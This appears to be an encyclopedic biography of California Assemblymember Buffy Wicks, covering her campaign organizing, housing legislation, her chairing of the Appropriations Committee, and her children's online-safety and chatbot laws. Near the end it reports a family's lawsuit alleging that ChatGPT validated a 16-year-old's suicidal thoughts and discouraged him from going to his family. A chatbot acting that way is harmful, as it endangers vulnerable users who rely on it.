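# Buffy Wicks: from campaign organizer to California Assemblymember and author of technology and AI laws

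## Organizing for Obama and the campaigns around it, 2003 to 2016

Buffy Wicks (born 1977) is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the state's lower house. She won her seat in 2018 and represents District 14, which is on the east side of San Francisco Bay and includes Berkeley, El Cerrito, Richmond and part of Oakland. According to the Assembly's *Biography*, she chairs the Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost, and previously chaired the Housing Committee for two years. *Who is Buffy Wicks?* (Neely, 2026) credits her with 56 bills in the 2025–2026 session and ranks her among the state's most influential and most polarizing housing lawmakers. She has also written laws on children's online safety and on labelling AI-made content. The Legislature is in recess until December 7, 2026, according to *Capitol Briefs* (Ehisen, 2026). A new session opens that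 day, and the Speaker, who leads the Assembly, can then reassign committee posts.

The author of a California bill is the member of the 80-seat Assembly or 40-seat Senate who introduces it, presents it at hearings, decides which amendments to accept and rounds up the votes. A joint author shares the role. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill, often supplies the first draft and campaigns for it. In Congress the word means the legislator, so national coverage often confuses the two. The bill goes first to the committee that handles its subject, then to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money, and then to a vote of the full house. Most bills need a simple majority, 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate. The other house then repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. The governor can sign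 the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto, but legislators almost never try.

### From Foresthill to Wake Up Wal-Mart

Wicks, the daughter of a U.S. Forest Service firefighter, grew up in a trailer in Foresthill, a small town in the Sierra Nevada foothills. She took classes at nearby Sierra College, a community college, while in high school and enrolled full time in 1995. According to a profile by California Community Colleges, the system that includes Sierra, she first did political work in those years, campaigning for a congressional candidate, Katie Hirning, and organizing events on campus. She transferred to the University of Washington, earned a bachelor's degree in political science and history, drove to Washington, D.C., and found a job with Bob Filner, then a Democratic congressman. She then enrolled in a master's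 program in peace and conflict studies in Spain.

In 2003 Wicks moved to the Bay Area and organized rallies against the Iraq war, then joined Howard Dean's campaign for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. Marshall Ganz, a Harvard lecturer who had organized farm workers alongside Cesar Chavez, trained Dean's New Hampshire staff in social movement methods such as one-on-one meetings and gatherings in supporters' homes. Ganz (2009), in *Organizing Obama*, counts Wicks among the young organizers who came out of that New Hampshire campaign, but Appleman (2009), in *Barack Obama-Organization, California*, a directory of campaign staff, lists her as working for Dean in Des Moines, Iowa. She may have worked in both states, but Iowa voted only eight days before New Hampshire, so an organizer in Des Moines would have missed most of Ganz's training. According to the community colleges' profile,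 she developed a national organizing model during the Dean campaign, but neither Ganz nor Appleman supports that claim.

Appleman also lists Wicks as manager of Jay Fetcher's 2004 campaign for the Colorado state senate. She then became political director of Wake Up Wal-Mart, which the United Food and Commercial Workers union funded to campaign against the retailer's labor practices.

### How the Obama teams worked

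Wicks joined Barack Obama's presidential campaign in 2007. Ganz writes that campaigns of that period usually paid people to knock on doors and make calls because managers thought volunteers were unreliable and hard to control. Obama's field staff ended up relying on volunteers to do much of the managing as well as the calling.

A HuffPost report from Ohio, published in October 2008, describes how one recruit went through the process. Glenna Fisher, a retired shipping manager at a steel factory in Middletown, had noted on Obama's website how she was willing to help. Ryan Clay, the paid field organizer for her town, called her and met her at a coffee shop. He asked her to find other volunteers, and she came back with names from a church service. Clay then tested her with harder jobs, without her knowing they were a test. When she had proved reliable, he met her again, explained everything a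 neighborhood team leader had to do, and gave her a binder with the duties in writing. Only then did he let her accept the role. After that, new volunteers in the area reported to Fisher's team instead of the staff. Fisher reported to Clay a couple of times a week, and her progress was measured against fixed goals and deadlines.

Jackie Bray, the Ohio field director, described the general version of this ladder. An organizer began with a one-on-one meeting, then asked the volunteer to organize something, usually a house meeting, or to bring at least seven new people into the office. A volunteer who did this then led a session of calls or door-knocking, where the organizer watched mainly how well the volunteer trained others. After that, the organizer offered the volunteer a post on the team. Anyone who failed at a step got coaching and another try.

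Each team had a leader and coordinators for canvassing, phone banks, data and sometimes recruitment. The data coordinator mattered because the campaign gave teams direct access to the voter file, the database of names and details used to make call lists. Campaigns seldom give volunteers that access. Ganz favors teams over the older practice of having one volunteer leader per precinct, arguing that a lone leader burns out or tries to control everything.

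Much of the training took place at a weekend course called Camp Obama. Participants first learned to tell a "story of self" about why they got involved, in under two minutes, on the theory that a personal story moves voters more than a list of policies. They then formed teams by congressional district, practiced recruiting and voter contact, and set goals. At a 2007 camp for the South, according to another HuffPost report, thirteen teams scheduled thirteen recruitment meetings before going home and used their cell phones to collect 284 promises to attend.

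Teams appealed to the paid staff because they extended the staff's reach. Clay had six teams and compared them to six offices around town. The Ohio campaign divided the state into 1,231 neighborhoods of eight to ten precincts each, and by early October it had teams in 85% of them. Building the teams took time. For a month organizers reported no voter contacts to headquarters, only meetings held and leaders recruited, and Christen Linke Young, who ran southwest Ohio, admitted this was frightening. Her region's teams later knocked on 10,300 doors in a single October weekend. That count doesn't measure votes won, and the reporter, a veteran of other campaigns, was openly enthusiastic.

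In *Groundbreakers*, McKenna and Han (2015) studied the model more systematically, using more than 70 in-depth interviews, 100 internal campaign documents and months of participant observation. They attribute the campaign's capacity to unpaid local people who took responsibility for their own neighborhoods months or years before Election Day, and they put the number of volunteers at 2.2 million. Their evidence is good on how the teams functioned but weaker on how many votes the teams won, because interviews and observation cannot separate the teams' effect from everything else that helped Obama. In a later article, *The Untilled Field of Field Campaigns*, Han and McKenna (2016) say they aim to describe things that most studies of field campaigns leave out.

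Jeremy Bird, who helped build the model the book describes, also contributed to it. He was Obama's field director in South Carolina and then ran the Ohio general election campaign. A library catalogue lists McKenna and Han as the authors and Bird as the writer of the foreword, while the Leading Change Network, an organizers' group, credits the book to McKenna, Bird and Han.

### California, Texas and Missouri

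In the first half of 2007 the campaign had field staff only in the four states that voted earliest. Elsewhere thousands of people signed up to volunteer, but hardly anyone put them to work. Wicks ran the desk for 14 western states from headquarters in Chicago. She started a national canvass day, which went better than the campaign had expected. By July, though, influential supporters in California were complaining that they saw nothing happening on the ground. Temo Figueroa, the national field director, decided to take Camp Obama on the road. He assigned Wicks to stage the first traveling sessions and asked Ganz to help.

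Wicks organized two camps, one in the Los Angeles area and one in the San Francisco area. Earlier camps in Chicago had taught technical skills to individuals, but participants in the California camps went home after two and a half days in teams, with roles and targets. By Ganz's count, the California camps launched 200 volunteer leadership teams in two weeks, with four organizers to coordinate them.

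Late that year, Wicks gave a different figure in an interview for Truthdig's *Obama Campaigners Work the Switchboards*. She said the campaign had a team of eight or nine people in each of the state's 53 congressional districts, and that these teams were putting together neighborhood teams. That makes about 450 people at the district level. Two hundred teams of that size would have needed about 1,700 people, so Ganz's number probably includes smaller teams or the neighborhood ones.

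By then she was California field director, under the state director, Mitchell Schwartz. Her volunteers started with people they knew and moved on to names from a statewide databank. The software let staff see which volunteers had made their calls. "We pull numbers every night," she told Truthdig's columnist, who mentioned having seen many such volunteer efforts fail. Ganz also credits her with developing an internet tool that let volunteers work through targeted lists from home. It later became "neighbor to neighbor", which the campaign used widely in the general election.

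Obama lost the California primary on February 5, 2008, so the columnist had a point. But the volunteers carried on, and Ganz reports that by June they could make 200,000 calls a day to other states. HuffPost's *Obama and His Field Force*, a volunteer's account, gives a total of 10 million calls between Obama's nomination speech and his victory. Mary Jane Stevenson ran the California field operation by then. She had no political experience before the summer of 2007, when she drove to Burbank for one of the camps Wicks organized. Stevenson deserves more credit than Wicks for the 10 million calls, but they are the best sign that the training had a lasting effect.

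Wicks had moved on to Texas as deputy field director and then to Missouri as state director for the general election, according to Calitics' *Former California Obama field director moves to Missouri*. Clinton won the Texas primary, but Obama won the caucuses and more delegates overall. John McCain carried Missouri by fewer than 4,000 votes. A 2016 press release from Hillary for California credits Wicks with running "state operations" in California, Texas and Missouri. This overstates her role, because Schwartz held that job in California and Wicks was a deputy in Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Famed organizer sees history in the making*, from June 2008, is more accurate in saying that she ran the grass-roots efforts in California and Texas.

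### Was she an architect of the model?

Much of the praise comes from sources with a reason to praise her. DemCast's biography *Buffy Wicks* calls her "an architect" of both Obama campaigns and credits her with innovating the organizing model "from right here in Oakland". The Clinton press release credited her with "a new model of outcome-based organizing". The Dayton Daily News' 2017 story *Former Obama staffers run for office to protect his legacy* reports that people credit her with the model that became the foundation of Obama's national strategy, but it doesn't identify those people.

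Ganz's paper is much better evidence because he wrote it in 2009, years before Wicks ran for office, and gives specifics. According to Ganz, Wicks and Bird belonged to a small core of organizers who set up footholds inside the campaign, trained staff in their approach and worked to "educate upwards". Jon Carson, who became national field director for the general election, was one of their first converts. However, Ganz was a participant with an interest in vindicating his own methods, and the paper is a conference draft with some figures still blank.

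The same paper also credits many other people. The leadership team structure came out of research that Ganz and the psychologist Ruth Wageman had done with the Sierra Club, whose training director helped Wicks adapt it for the first California camp. Bird had meanwhile built the South Carolina campaign on house meetings, which numbered about 400 by October 2007. Another trainer, Joy Cushman, took the team structure there after a camp in Atlanta. When the field leaders met in Chicago in May and June 2008 to agree on a common approach, they drew mostly on the Iowa and South Carolina campaigns.

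It is fair to call Wicks "an architect" but not "the architect." She took an idea from the Sierra Club research, tried it at scale in California, the most populous state, and helped persuade her superiors that it worked. The Oakland claim is overstated, because the first camp was in Burbank.

### The White House, Operation Vote and two Clinton jobs

After the election, Wicks became deputy director of the White House Office of Public Engagement, which handles the president's dealings with outside groups. She organized groups that supported the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that widened health insurance coverage. According to the Clinton press release, she also worked on financial regulation, and according to the community colleges' profile, on Sonia Sotomayor's confirmation to the Supreme Court. Morain, writing for the news site CalMatters in 2018, called her an integral part of the effort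 to build support for the health law. These accounts describe her job and praise her, but none links a particular vote or provision to her work.

Sources differ on when Wicks left the White House. Vote Smart, which compiles candidates' records, has her there from 2009 to 2010, then at the consulting firm AKPD Message and Media until 2011, then on Obama's re-election campaign. JoinCalifornia's *Buffy Wicks*, an entry in an archive of state elections, gives 2009 to 2012. The Assembly's biography mentions six years of service to Obama, but that figure must include the campaigns, so it doesn't establish when she left. Vote Smart's version is more plausible because it accounts for the years between 2010 and 2012, and because everything the biographies credit to her at the White House was finished by the summer of 2010. The end date remains uncertain without a White House personnel record.

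For the 2012 election she was national director of Operation Vote, the part of Obama's re-election campaign that mobilized particular groups of voters, including African Americans, Latinos, women and young people. According to the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service's *Buffy Wicks*, she directed the whole national get-out-the-vote effort, a larger role than the other biographies describe.

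Wicks had made her name organizing unpaid volunteers, but her next big post was at a group that raised large donations. In 2014 and 2015 she was executive director of Priorities USA Action, a super PAC. Such a committee may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate that spending with a candidate. The group had backed Obama, and Wicks refocused it on supporting Hillary Clinton's coming presidential run.

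Clinton's campaign named Wicks its California director on April 22, 2016, less than seven weeks before the June 7 primary. She was already working for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Clinton won the state's primary and lost the presidency in November. Wicks has given more than one reason for then running for office herself. In the community colleges' profile, the reason is Clinton's defeat. In 2017 she told a reporter that it was the Republican attempt to repeal the health care law. In 2026 she told Neely's publication about a blog post on housing costs by Scott Wiener, a San Francisco politician, which she had read while working for Clinton.

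## Election, housing law and the Appropriations Committee

Wicks first ran for office in 2018, in District 15, where Tony Thurmond was giving up his seat to run for state schools superintendent. (Redistricting made it District 14 in 2022.) All candidates in a California primary share one ballot, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party, so in a district this Democratic, both are often Democrats. Twelve people ran in the June primary, eleven of them Democrats. Wicks finished first with 31.4%. Jovanka Beckles, a Richmond city councilmember, came second with 15.8%, 726 votes ahead of Dan Kalb of the Oakland City Council.

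Wicks campaigned through house parties, much as Obama's organizers had. She was the only leading candidate who held no public office, according to KQED, and the parties let her introduce herself to voters. The Democrats in the race agreed on most things, but Wicks differed from the others on rent control and charter schools. She wanted to change the Costa-Hawkins Act, which limits the rent control that California cities can impose, so that buildings would come under rent control once they reached a certain age. She opposed full repeal because she thought it would stop new construction. She also declined to join other Democrats in calling for a moratorium on new charter schools.

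Obama endorsed Wicks for the general election. The Democratic Socialists of America and the California Labor Federation endorsed Beckles, although Wicks had worked on a union-funded campaign against Wal-Mart. According to Morain's report, Steve Smith of the federation explained that Beckles had been a solid vote for working people and Wicks was less of a known quantity. Wicks won by 104,583 votes to 90,406, or 53.6% to 46.4%.

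### The argument about her donors

Wicks had what KQED called an enormous war chest, most of it from donors outside the district. David Axelrod and David Plouffe, who had run Obama's 2008 campaign, gave money, as did the state's medical and dental associations. During the primary, Govern for California, a political action committee, spent more than $450,000 on a campaign for Wicks that it ran separately from her own. By the start of the general election, Wicks had $101,000 left and Beckles had $25,000.

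Her critics still bring up this money. In October 2026, *Screw realistic*, the Oakland Review of Books' endorsement of her opponent, complained that Wicks had made her name fighting Wal-Mart and officially opposes big money in politics, yet took help from a network funded by a Walmart heir. The publication's editors see the 2018 race as the party establishment's response to local supporters of Bernie Sanders.

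Wicks presented her connections as a qualification, telling KQED, "I have the experience and the relationships and the skills." That is a reasonable answer to the charge that she was an outsider, but it doesn't address whether she would owe her donors anything. The critics don't tie any particular vote she cast to a donor. The money probably made her, a first-time candidate, known in a field of twelve.

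She has not had a close race since. She won 84.7% in 2020, 88.4% in 2022 and 68.5% in 2024, when her opponent was another Democrat, Margot Smith. In 2026 she faced Mark Rendón, a Green Party candidate who had taught music in Oakland's schools for thirty years. In the California Secretary of State's partial count of the June primary, *State Assembly District 14* (2026), she had 81.4%, Rendón just under 10% and a Republican just under 9%. In November she beat Rendón by 137,255 votes to 38,049, or 78.3% to 21.7%. His share had more than doubled since the primary, an increase too large to have come only from Republican voters who no longer had a candidate. The state has until December 11 to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

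The Oakland Review of Books backed Rendón but conceded that Wicks was certain to win and had become "her own power base". Much of that power comes from her committee posts. She chaired the Housing Committee until November 2023, when Speaker Robert Rivas moved her to Appropriations. Rivas also won re-election in November 2026, when Democrats took 68 of the 80 seats, the most in the party's history. Whoever is Speaker will therefore have more members than ever competing for committee chairs.

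### Housing

Housing is Wicks's main subject, and she has often worked on it with Scott Wiener. In 2016 she read a blog post in which Wiener argued that market-rate housing (homes without price controls or subsidies) plays a large part in lowering housing costs. Supporters of this view call themselves YIMBYs, for "yes in my backyard". Wicks told Neely's publication that the post changed how she saw the state's housing crisis. It also helps explain her 2018 position on rent control, which she judged largely by its effect on construction. Neely describes Wicks as the likely heir to Wiener's role in Sacramento.

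Her best-known housing law is AB 2011, from 2022. Developers who wanted to build apartments on land zoned for shops or offices usually needed the city to rezone it, which could mean public hearings and an environmental study. Under AB 2011, the city must approve a project without those steps if it meets written standards for location, affordability and construction wages. Neely estimates that the exemption from environmental review alone saves months or more.

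In 2024 she led a compromise on the "builder's remedy", which lets developers bypass local zoning in cities that have no state-approved housing plan. Her bill, AB 1893, kept the remedy but limited how dense the projects could be.

The following year Wicks sought to limit environmental review more broadly. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), a 1970 law, requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Opponents of a project can sue if they think the study is inadequate, and the delay alone may stop the project. Wicks's AB 609 proposed exempting most housing in already built-up areas if it complied with local plans. Legislators moved the exemption into a budget bill, AB 130, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on June 30, 2025. According to the Oakland Review of Books, some people expected Wicks to run for governor afterward. She also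 coauthored Wiener's SB 79, signed that October, which allows more homes near transit stops.

By Neely's count, Wicks had 56 bills, four more than in the previous session, but she has played down such totals. In a November 2025 blog post, she wrote that in 2026 she wanted "fewer bill signing ceremonies and more ribbon cuttings", and that the real test was whether affordable homes got built quickly.

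Outside housing and technology, Wicks's major bills include AB 2223, from 2022, which protects people from prosecution or civil penalties over a miscarriage, stillbirth or abortion. Anti-abortion campaigners said it would legalize infanticide, because it also mentioned "perinatal death", a term that can cover the first weeks after birth. The bill covers only perinatal deaths from causes that arose in the womb, and authorities can still investigate a newborn's death.

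### The transfer tax fight of 2026

In June 2026 Wicks took up AB 736, a proposal to cap the transfer taxes that local governments charge when a property is sold. The cap would be 1.5% of the price in most places and 3% in cities that already charged more than 3%, such as San Francisco and Culver City. The proposal drew opposition from both progressives and realtors.

AB 736 would have sharply reduced Measure ULA, a transfer tax that Los Angeles voters approved in 2022 and that reaches 5.95% on property sales above $10.6 million. San Francisco would have had to halve its top rate of 6%, which city officials estimated would cost up to $100 million a year. Developers such as Hudson Pacific and Kilroy Realty supported the bill because high transfer taxes make it more expensive to buy commercial buildings and convert them to housing.

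AB 736 was also a tactical response to a ballot measure that the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association was promoting to cap these taxes at 0.11% statewide. The bill offered a milder limit that would let cities keep much of their revenue. Progressives objected that it would still stop local governments from taxing expensive property to pay for affordable housing.

Realtors had the opposite complaint, that the bill would raise the cap in California's 361 general-law cities, which have less freedom to set taxes than charter cities and already had a lower cap. Neely gives that existing cap as 1.1%, but the state rate is $1.10 per $1,000, or 0.11%. At the correct rate, the maximum tax on a $1 million home would go from $1,100 to $15,000. A city would still have to adopt the higher rate, but the California Association of Realtors had good reason to send its members a "red alert".

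The bill was still pending when Neely wrote about it on June 25. By the fall, the Jarvis association and Democratic leaders had struck a last-minute deal that put Proposition 43 on the November ballot in place of a more extensive measure. Wicks wrote Proposition 43 but was also "adamantly opposed" to it, according to the Oakland Review of Books. The Review uses this as its main example of her habit of being on both sides of an issue. It concedes that her version was less harmful than the one it replaced because it was not retroactive. Writing a measure one opposes makes sense if the alternative is worse and likely to pass. Wicks had used similar reasoning in June, when she offered a 1.5% cap as an alternative to one of 0.11%.

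### How the suspense file works

As chair of Appropriations, Wicks has influence over bills on every subject. Twice a year, the Appropriations Committee in each house goes through its suspense file, the list of costlier bills it has set aside to decide together. LAist's *California lawmakers kill crime bills, keep reparations proposals alive* (2024) gives the thresholds as $50,000 from the state's general fund or $150,000 from a special fund. Those are small sums in a state budget, so the file includes hundreds of bills. A bill the committee holds is normally dead for the year.

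On August 15, 2024, for example, Wicks chaired a hearing with 315 Senate bills on the agenda, by her count, listed alphabetically by author. She opened by thanking the staff and warning that a "pretty constrained budget environment" had affected the decisions. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), one member then moved the first bill and another seconded it. Wicks announced that, unless anyone objected, the same motion and second would apply to every other bill that passed.

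From then on Wicks read out results, giving each bill's number, author, subject in a few words, and outcome. For those that passed she also gave the vote in shorthand: an "A roll call" for general agreement, a "B roll call" for a split along party lines, or "Republicans not voting". No one testified or debated a bill. She described amendments in a phrase at most, and said the wording would in most cases be online the following Monday.

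At this speed, Wicks misread several bill numbers and corrected them. She announced that a bill on spaying and neutering pets was dead, then that it had passed with cost-saving amendments. She also reversed herself on SB 1238, a bill on psychiatric facilities, and said it had passed, but the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024), the official list of results, still shows it as held.

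The committee held about 95 bills, or 30%, according to the transcript. LAist counted about 100 of 313. The Senate committee, which considered Assembly bills the same day, held 174 of 515.

### The AI bills at the August hearing

Eight of the Senate bills dealt directly with AI or automated decision systems. The committee passed six and held two.

| Bill | Author | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
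| SB 892 | Padilla | State purchases of automated decision tools | Passed; contracting moratorium delayed |
| SB 893 | Padilla | AI research hub | Held |
| SB 896 | Dodd | Generative AI | Passed; scope narrowed |
| SB 933 | Wahab | AI-generated images | Held |
| SB 942 | Becker | Identifying AI-made content | Passed; start delayed, technical changes |
| SB 1047 | Wiener | Safety of frontier AI models | Passed; reporting and auditing rules changed |
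| SB 1120 | Becker | AI in health insurers' coverage reviews | Passed |
| SB 1288 | Becker | AI working group | Passed |

SB 1047 was the most contested bill, and the industry fought it hard. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and to adopt written safety plans. Near the end of the hearing, Wicks announced that it had passed on a B roll call, with "author's amendments" that changed its reporting and auditing requirements and narrowed the provisions on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. The committee's Democrats vote yes on a B roll call, so Wicks presumably voted to send the bill to the floor.

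Author's amendments are changes that a bill's author has offered or accepted, and the author of this bill was Wiener. The AI company Anthropic had asked for amendments in a letter that July, and Wiener said he had accepted several of its proposals. As chair, Wicks may have influenced the outcome in private, but the announcement at the hearing is not evidence that she did so or that she negotiated the amendments.

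Her public comment on the subject was cautious. She told CapRadio that many legislators were looking for rules that would allow "guardrails to exist while not stifling innovation". That sentence would fit a supporter of SB 1047 or someone who wanted it weakened. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower successor, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. (The SB 53 that Wicks read out in August 2024 was an unrelated bill on storing guns. The numbering starts again with each two-year session.)

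### Secrecy and the budget

CapRadio called the suspense process "somewhat opaque", and LAist described it as a notorious way to kill politically awkward bills. Wicks's defense is that the state was short of money, and Newsom and the Legislature had in fact closed a $47 billion budget gap in June 2024. Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate's Appropriations Committee, also defended the cuts on cost grounds but admitted that the process was "an inexact process".

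Some of the bills were held because of the budget. Over the previous decade, the two committees had held about 25% of the bills on their suspense files, according to the lobbyist Chris Micheli. At that rate, Wicks's committee would have held about 79 bills rather than the 95 it did hold. Many of the amendments also saved money by dropping a report, shrinking a pilot program or postponing a start date.

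Cost is a weaker explanation for which bills died. Wicks said the committee had prioritized several bills on reparations for Black Californians even though some were expensive, which is a legitimate political choice. Other amendments changed policy in ways that had little to do with state spending, such as exempting minors from a bill on the distribution of intimate images.

Party also seems to have mattered. In the transcript, the committee held 20 of the 39 bills by Republican senators, compared with a little over a quarter of the rest. Marie Alvarado-Gil, who had just left the Democrats for the Republicans, had seven of her nine bills held. Without her, the Republican figure falls to 13 out of 30, still well above the Democrats' rate. Some of the gap may reflect subject matter, since Republicans carried several crime bills, and longer sentences cost the state money. After the committee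 held a bill by Brian Jones, the Senate Republican leader, for stricter reviews before the release of sexually violent predators, he accused Assembly Democratic leaders of complicity in protecting the predators.

All twelve of Caballero's own bills passed. That same day she was ruling on Assembly bills, including one by Wicks on payments for news, which Caballero's committee sent to the Senate Rules Committee. This looks like an exchange of favors but may not have been one, since Steven Bradford, who had no such role, got all nine of his bills through. Without stated reasons, nobody outside the process can tell whether a bill passed as a favor or because it was inexpensive and well drafted. The committees can be justified in holding a bill for budget reasons, but they should still explain the decision.

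Wicks has a more direct stake in Assembly bills, because her own go through the committee she chairs whenever they cost enough, as do those of colleagues whose votes she needs. In 2024, AB 2200, a plan for state-run health insurance, died in her committee, and the reason given was again the budget. Wicks had cosponsored an earlier single-payer bill, AB 1400, and the Oakland Review of Books treats this as another case of her being on both sides. But the plan would cost far more than almost any other bill on the file, so the budget argument is much stronger here than for most of the bills she read out in August.

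## Children's online safety, from design rules to AI chatbots

From 2016 until she ran for the Assembly in 2018, Wicks was California campaign director at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. After her election she joined the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which hears most technology bills.

In an April 2026 press release from her office, *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, Wicks said that being "the mom of two little girls" motivated her work every day. She also said she had heard devastating stories from parents whose children had been hurt by the technology, including some who had lost a child.

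### The Age-Appropriate Design Code

Her first major technology law was AB 2273, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which she wrote in 2022 with Jordan Cunningham, a Republican. They modelled it on a British code. It applies to any business with an online service that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the service isn't aimed at them.

Before offering a new service or feature, such a business must assess in writing how the design could harm children and plan how to reduce the harm. It must estimate its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Default privacy settings must be high. The business must also explain its policies in language children can follow, give them tools to exercise their privacy rights, and show them when someone is monitoring or tracking them. The act also restricts what businesses may do with children's data and bans "dark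 patterns", which K-12 Dive describes as interfaces that can lead children to give up more personal data than expected or to act against their own well-being.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued in December 2022, arguing that the act forces private companies to assess or restrict speech under the guise of safety. The argument is strongest against the written assessments, because a business had to judge whether its service might expose children to harmful content and then address that risk. That comes close to the state telling companies which lawful speech to keep from minors. A federal judge blocked the whole act in 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the assessments but told the judge to reconsider the rest. In 2025 the judge blocked the whole act again.

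The Ninth Circuit ruled on the second appeal on March 12, 2026. NetChoice had challenged parts of the act "on their face", asking the court to strike them down for everyone instead of excusing one company in one situation. To win such a challenge on free-speech grounds, a challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the judges found that NetChoice had not met this standard for the act's definition of covered businesses or for the age estimates. But they agreed that the limits on using children's data and the ban on dark patterns were probably too vague to be constitutional.

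Both sides declared victory. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked, while *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the ruling as a reversal "in large part". They differ mostly because they count different things. The lower court had blocked the entire act, including duties that NetChoice had not challenged individually, such as the high-privacy defaults, and the ruling lifted the block on those duties.

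Lawyers also disagreed about what companies had to do next. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* treats many provisions as already enforceable, while the client alert *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* gives April 2 as the date they might take effect. Holland & Knight (2026) were more doubtful, noting that NetChoice could renew its challenge in the lower court and that the state agreed to hold off on enforcement the last time NetChoice did so.

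In spring 2026, companies could not be sure that California would enforce even the parts of the act that the court no longer blocked, which mostly concern privacy and age. The injunction still covered the assessments and the dark-pattern ban, the act's main tools for changing how companies design their products.

### An age signal from the device

AB 2273 left each business to work out its users' ages. AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, moves most of that work to the device. Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

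When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the user's age. A parent can enter it for a child. The system then places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the age bracket from the operating system or app store. The developer doesn't need the user's birth date.

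From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, notes that this applies wherever the person uses the application, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. This rule is probably the most important part of AB 1043, because many child-protection laws apply only when a company knows it is dealing with a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

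The law's weak point is that users only have to state an age, although the headline of Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025) calls this verification. A twelve-year-old who sets up a phone alone can claim to be thirty, and every app will then receive the wrong age bracket. Utah, Texas and Louisiana have stricter laws, which require app stores to verify ages and to block minors' downloads unless a parent approves, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. California requires neither. Its law involves collecting less sensitive information and lets teenagers download apps without a parent's approval, but it relies on whoever sets up the device to give the correct age.

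Google and Meta supported AB 1043, though PYMNTS noted that technology companies had opposed similar measures elsewhere. They had practical reasons to support this one because it spares app stores from collecting identity documents and gives developers an age signal they don't have to produce themselves. Wicks's former employer, Common Sense Media, also praised the bill, calling it a landmark in *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025).

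Hollywood studios opposed the bill late in the session. Families often share one streaming account, with a separate profile and permissions for each child, and the studios feared that an age attached to the device would conflict with those settings. In his signing message, Newsom asked legislators to address shared accounts before the law took effect.

Open-source developers raised a different problem in early 2026. AB 1043 applies to whoever develops, licenses or controls an operating system for a general-purpose computer, which can include volunteers who give their software away. MidnightBSD, a small free operating system, responded by changing its license to bar Californians from using it on desktop computers from January 2027. Volunteer projects often have no app store, no central record of users and no money for penalties, and anyone can copy the code and remove the age question. Their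 complaint is fair, since the law suits Apple and Google much better than it suits them. The basic mechanism nevertheless survived the 2026 session. A September 2026 guide to the chatbot law by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, describes the same setup question, launch request and four brackets.

### From a veto to two bills

On the day he signed AB 1043, Newsom also acted on two bills about companion chatbots, AI systems that can simulate a continuing personal relationship with a user. He signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, which required companies that offer these chatbots to adopt protocols for conversations about suicide and to tell users they knew to be minors that they were talking to an AI. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having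 sexually explicit conversations.

Legislative analyses credit AB 1064 to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan alone, so Wicks played at most a secondary part in it. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In Contra Costa News' *Governor Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025), James Steyer, who runs Common Sense, blamed the "tech lobby" for the bill's defeat.

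Newsom's stated reason was that the bill might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. That concern was reasonable because a general-purpose chatbot can produce almost anything in response to some prompt. A company could hardly claim that a harmful answer was unforeseeable, so its safest course would have been to block minors. Newsom promised to work on a replacement in 2026.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their rival ballot initiatives into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Other child-safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the Legislature, and the partners dropped it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), Wicks and Bauer-Kahan then built on the initiative's framework in AB 2023, and Padilla did the same in a parallel bill, SB 1119. The legislators sponsored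 the bills themselves.

The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from going to his family for help. His mother, Maria Raine, testified for the bills.

In response to the veto, the bills shifted the test from what a chatbot was capable of to what its operator had done to make it safe. They kept much of AB 1064's list of harmful behavior but required operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent it. An operator that tests its product and takes sensible precautions therefore has a defense if the chatbot still gives an occasional bad answer, and doesn't have to exclude minors to avoid liability.

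### What Adam's Law requires

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers both general-purpose chatbots and apps sold as companions if they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

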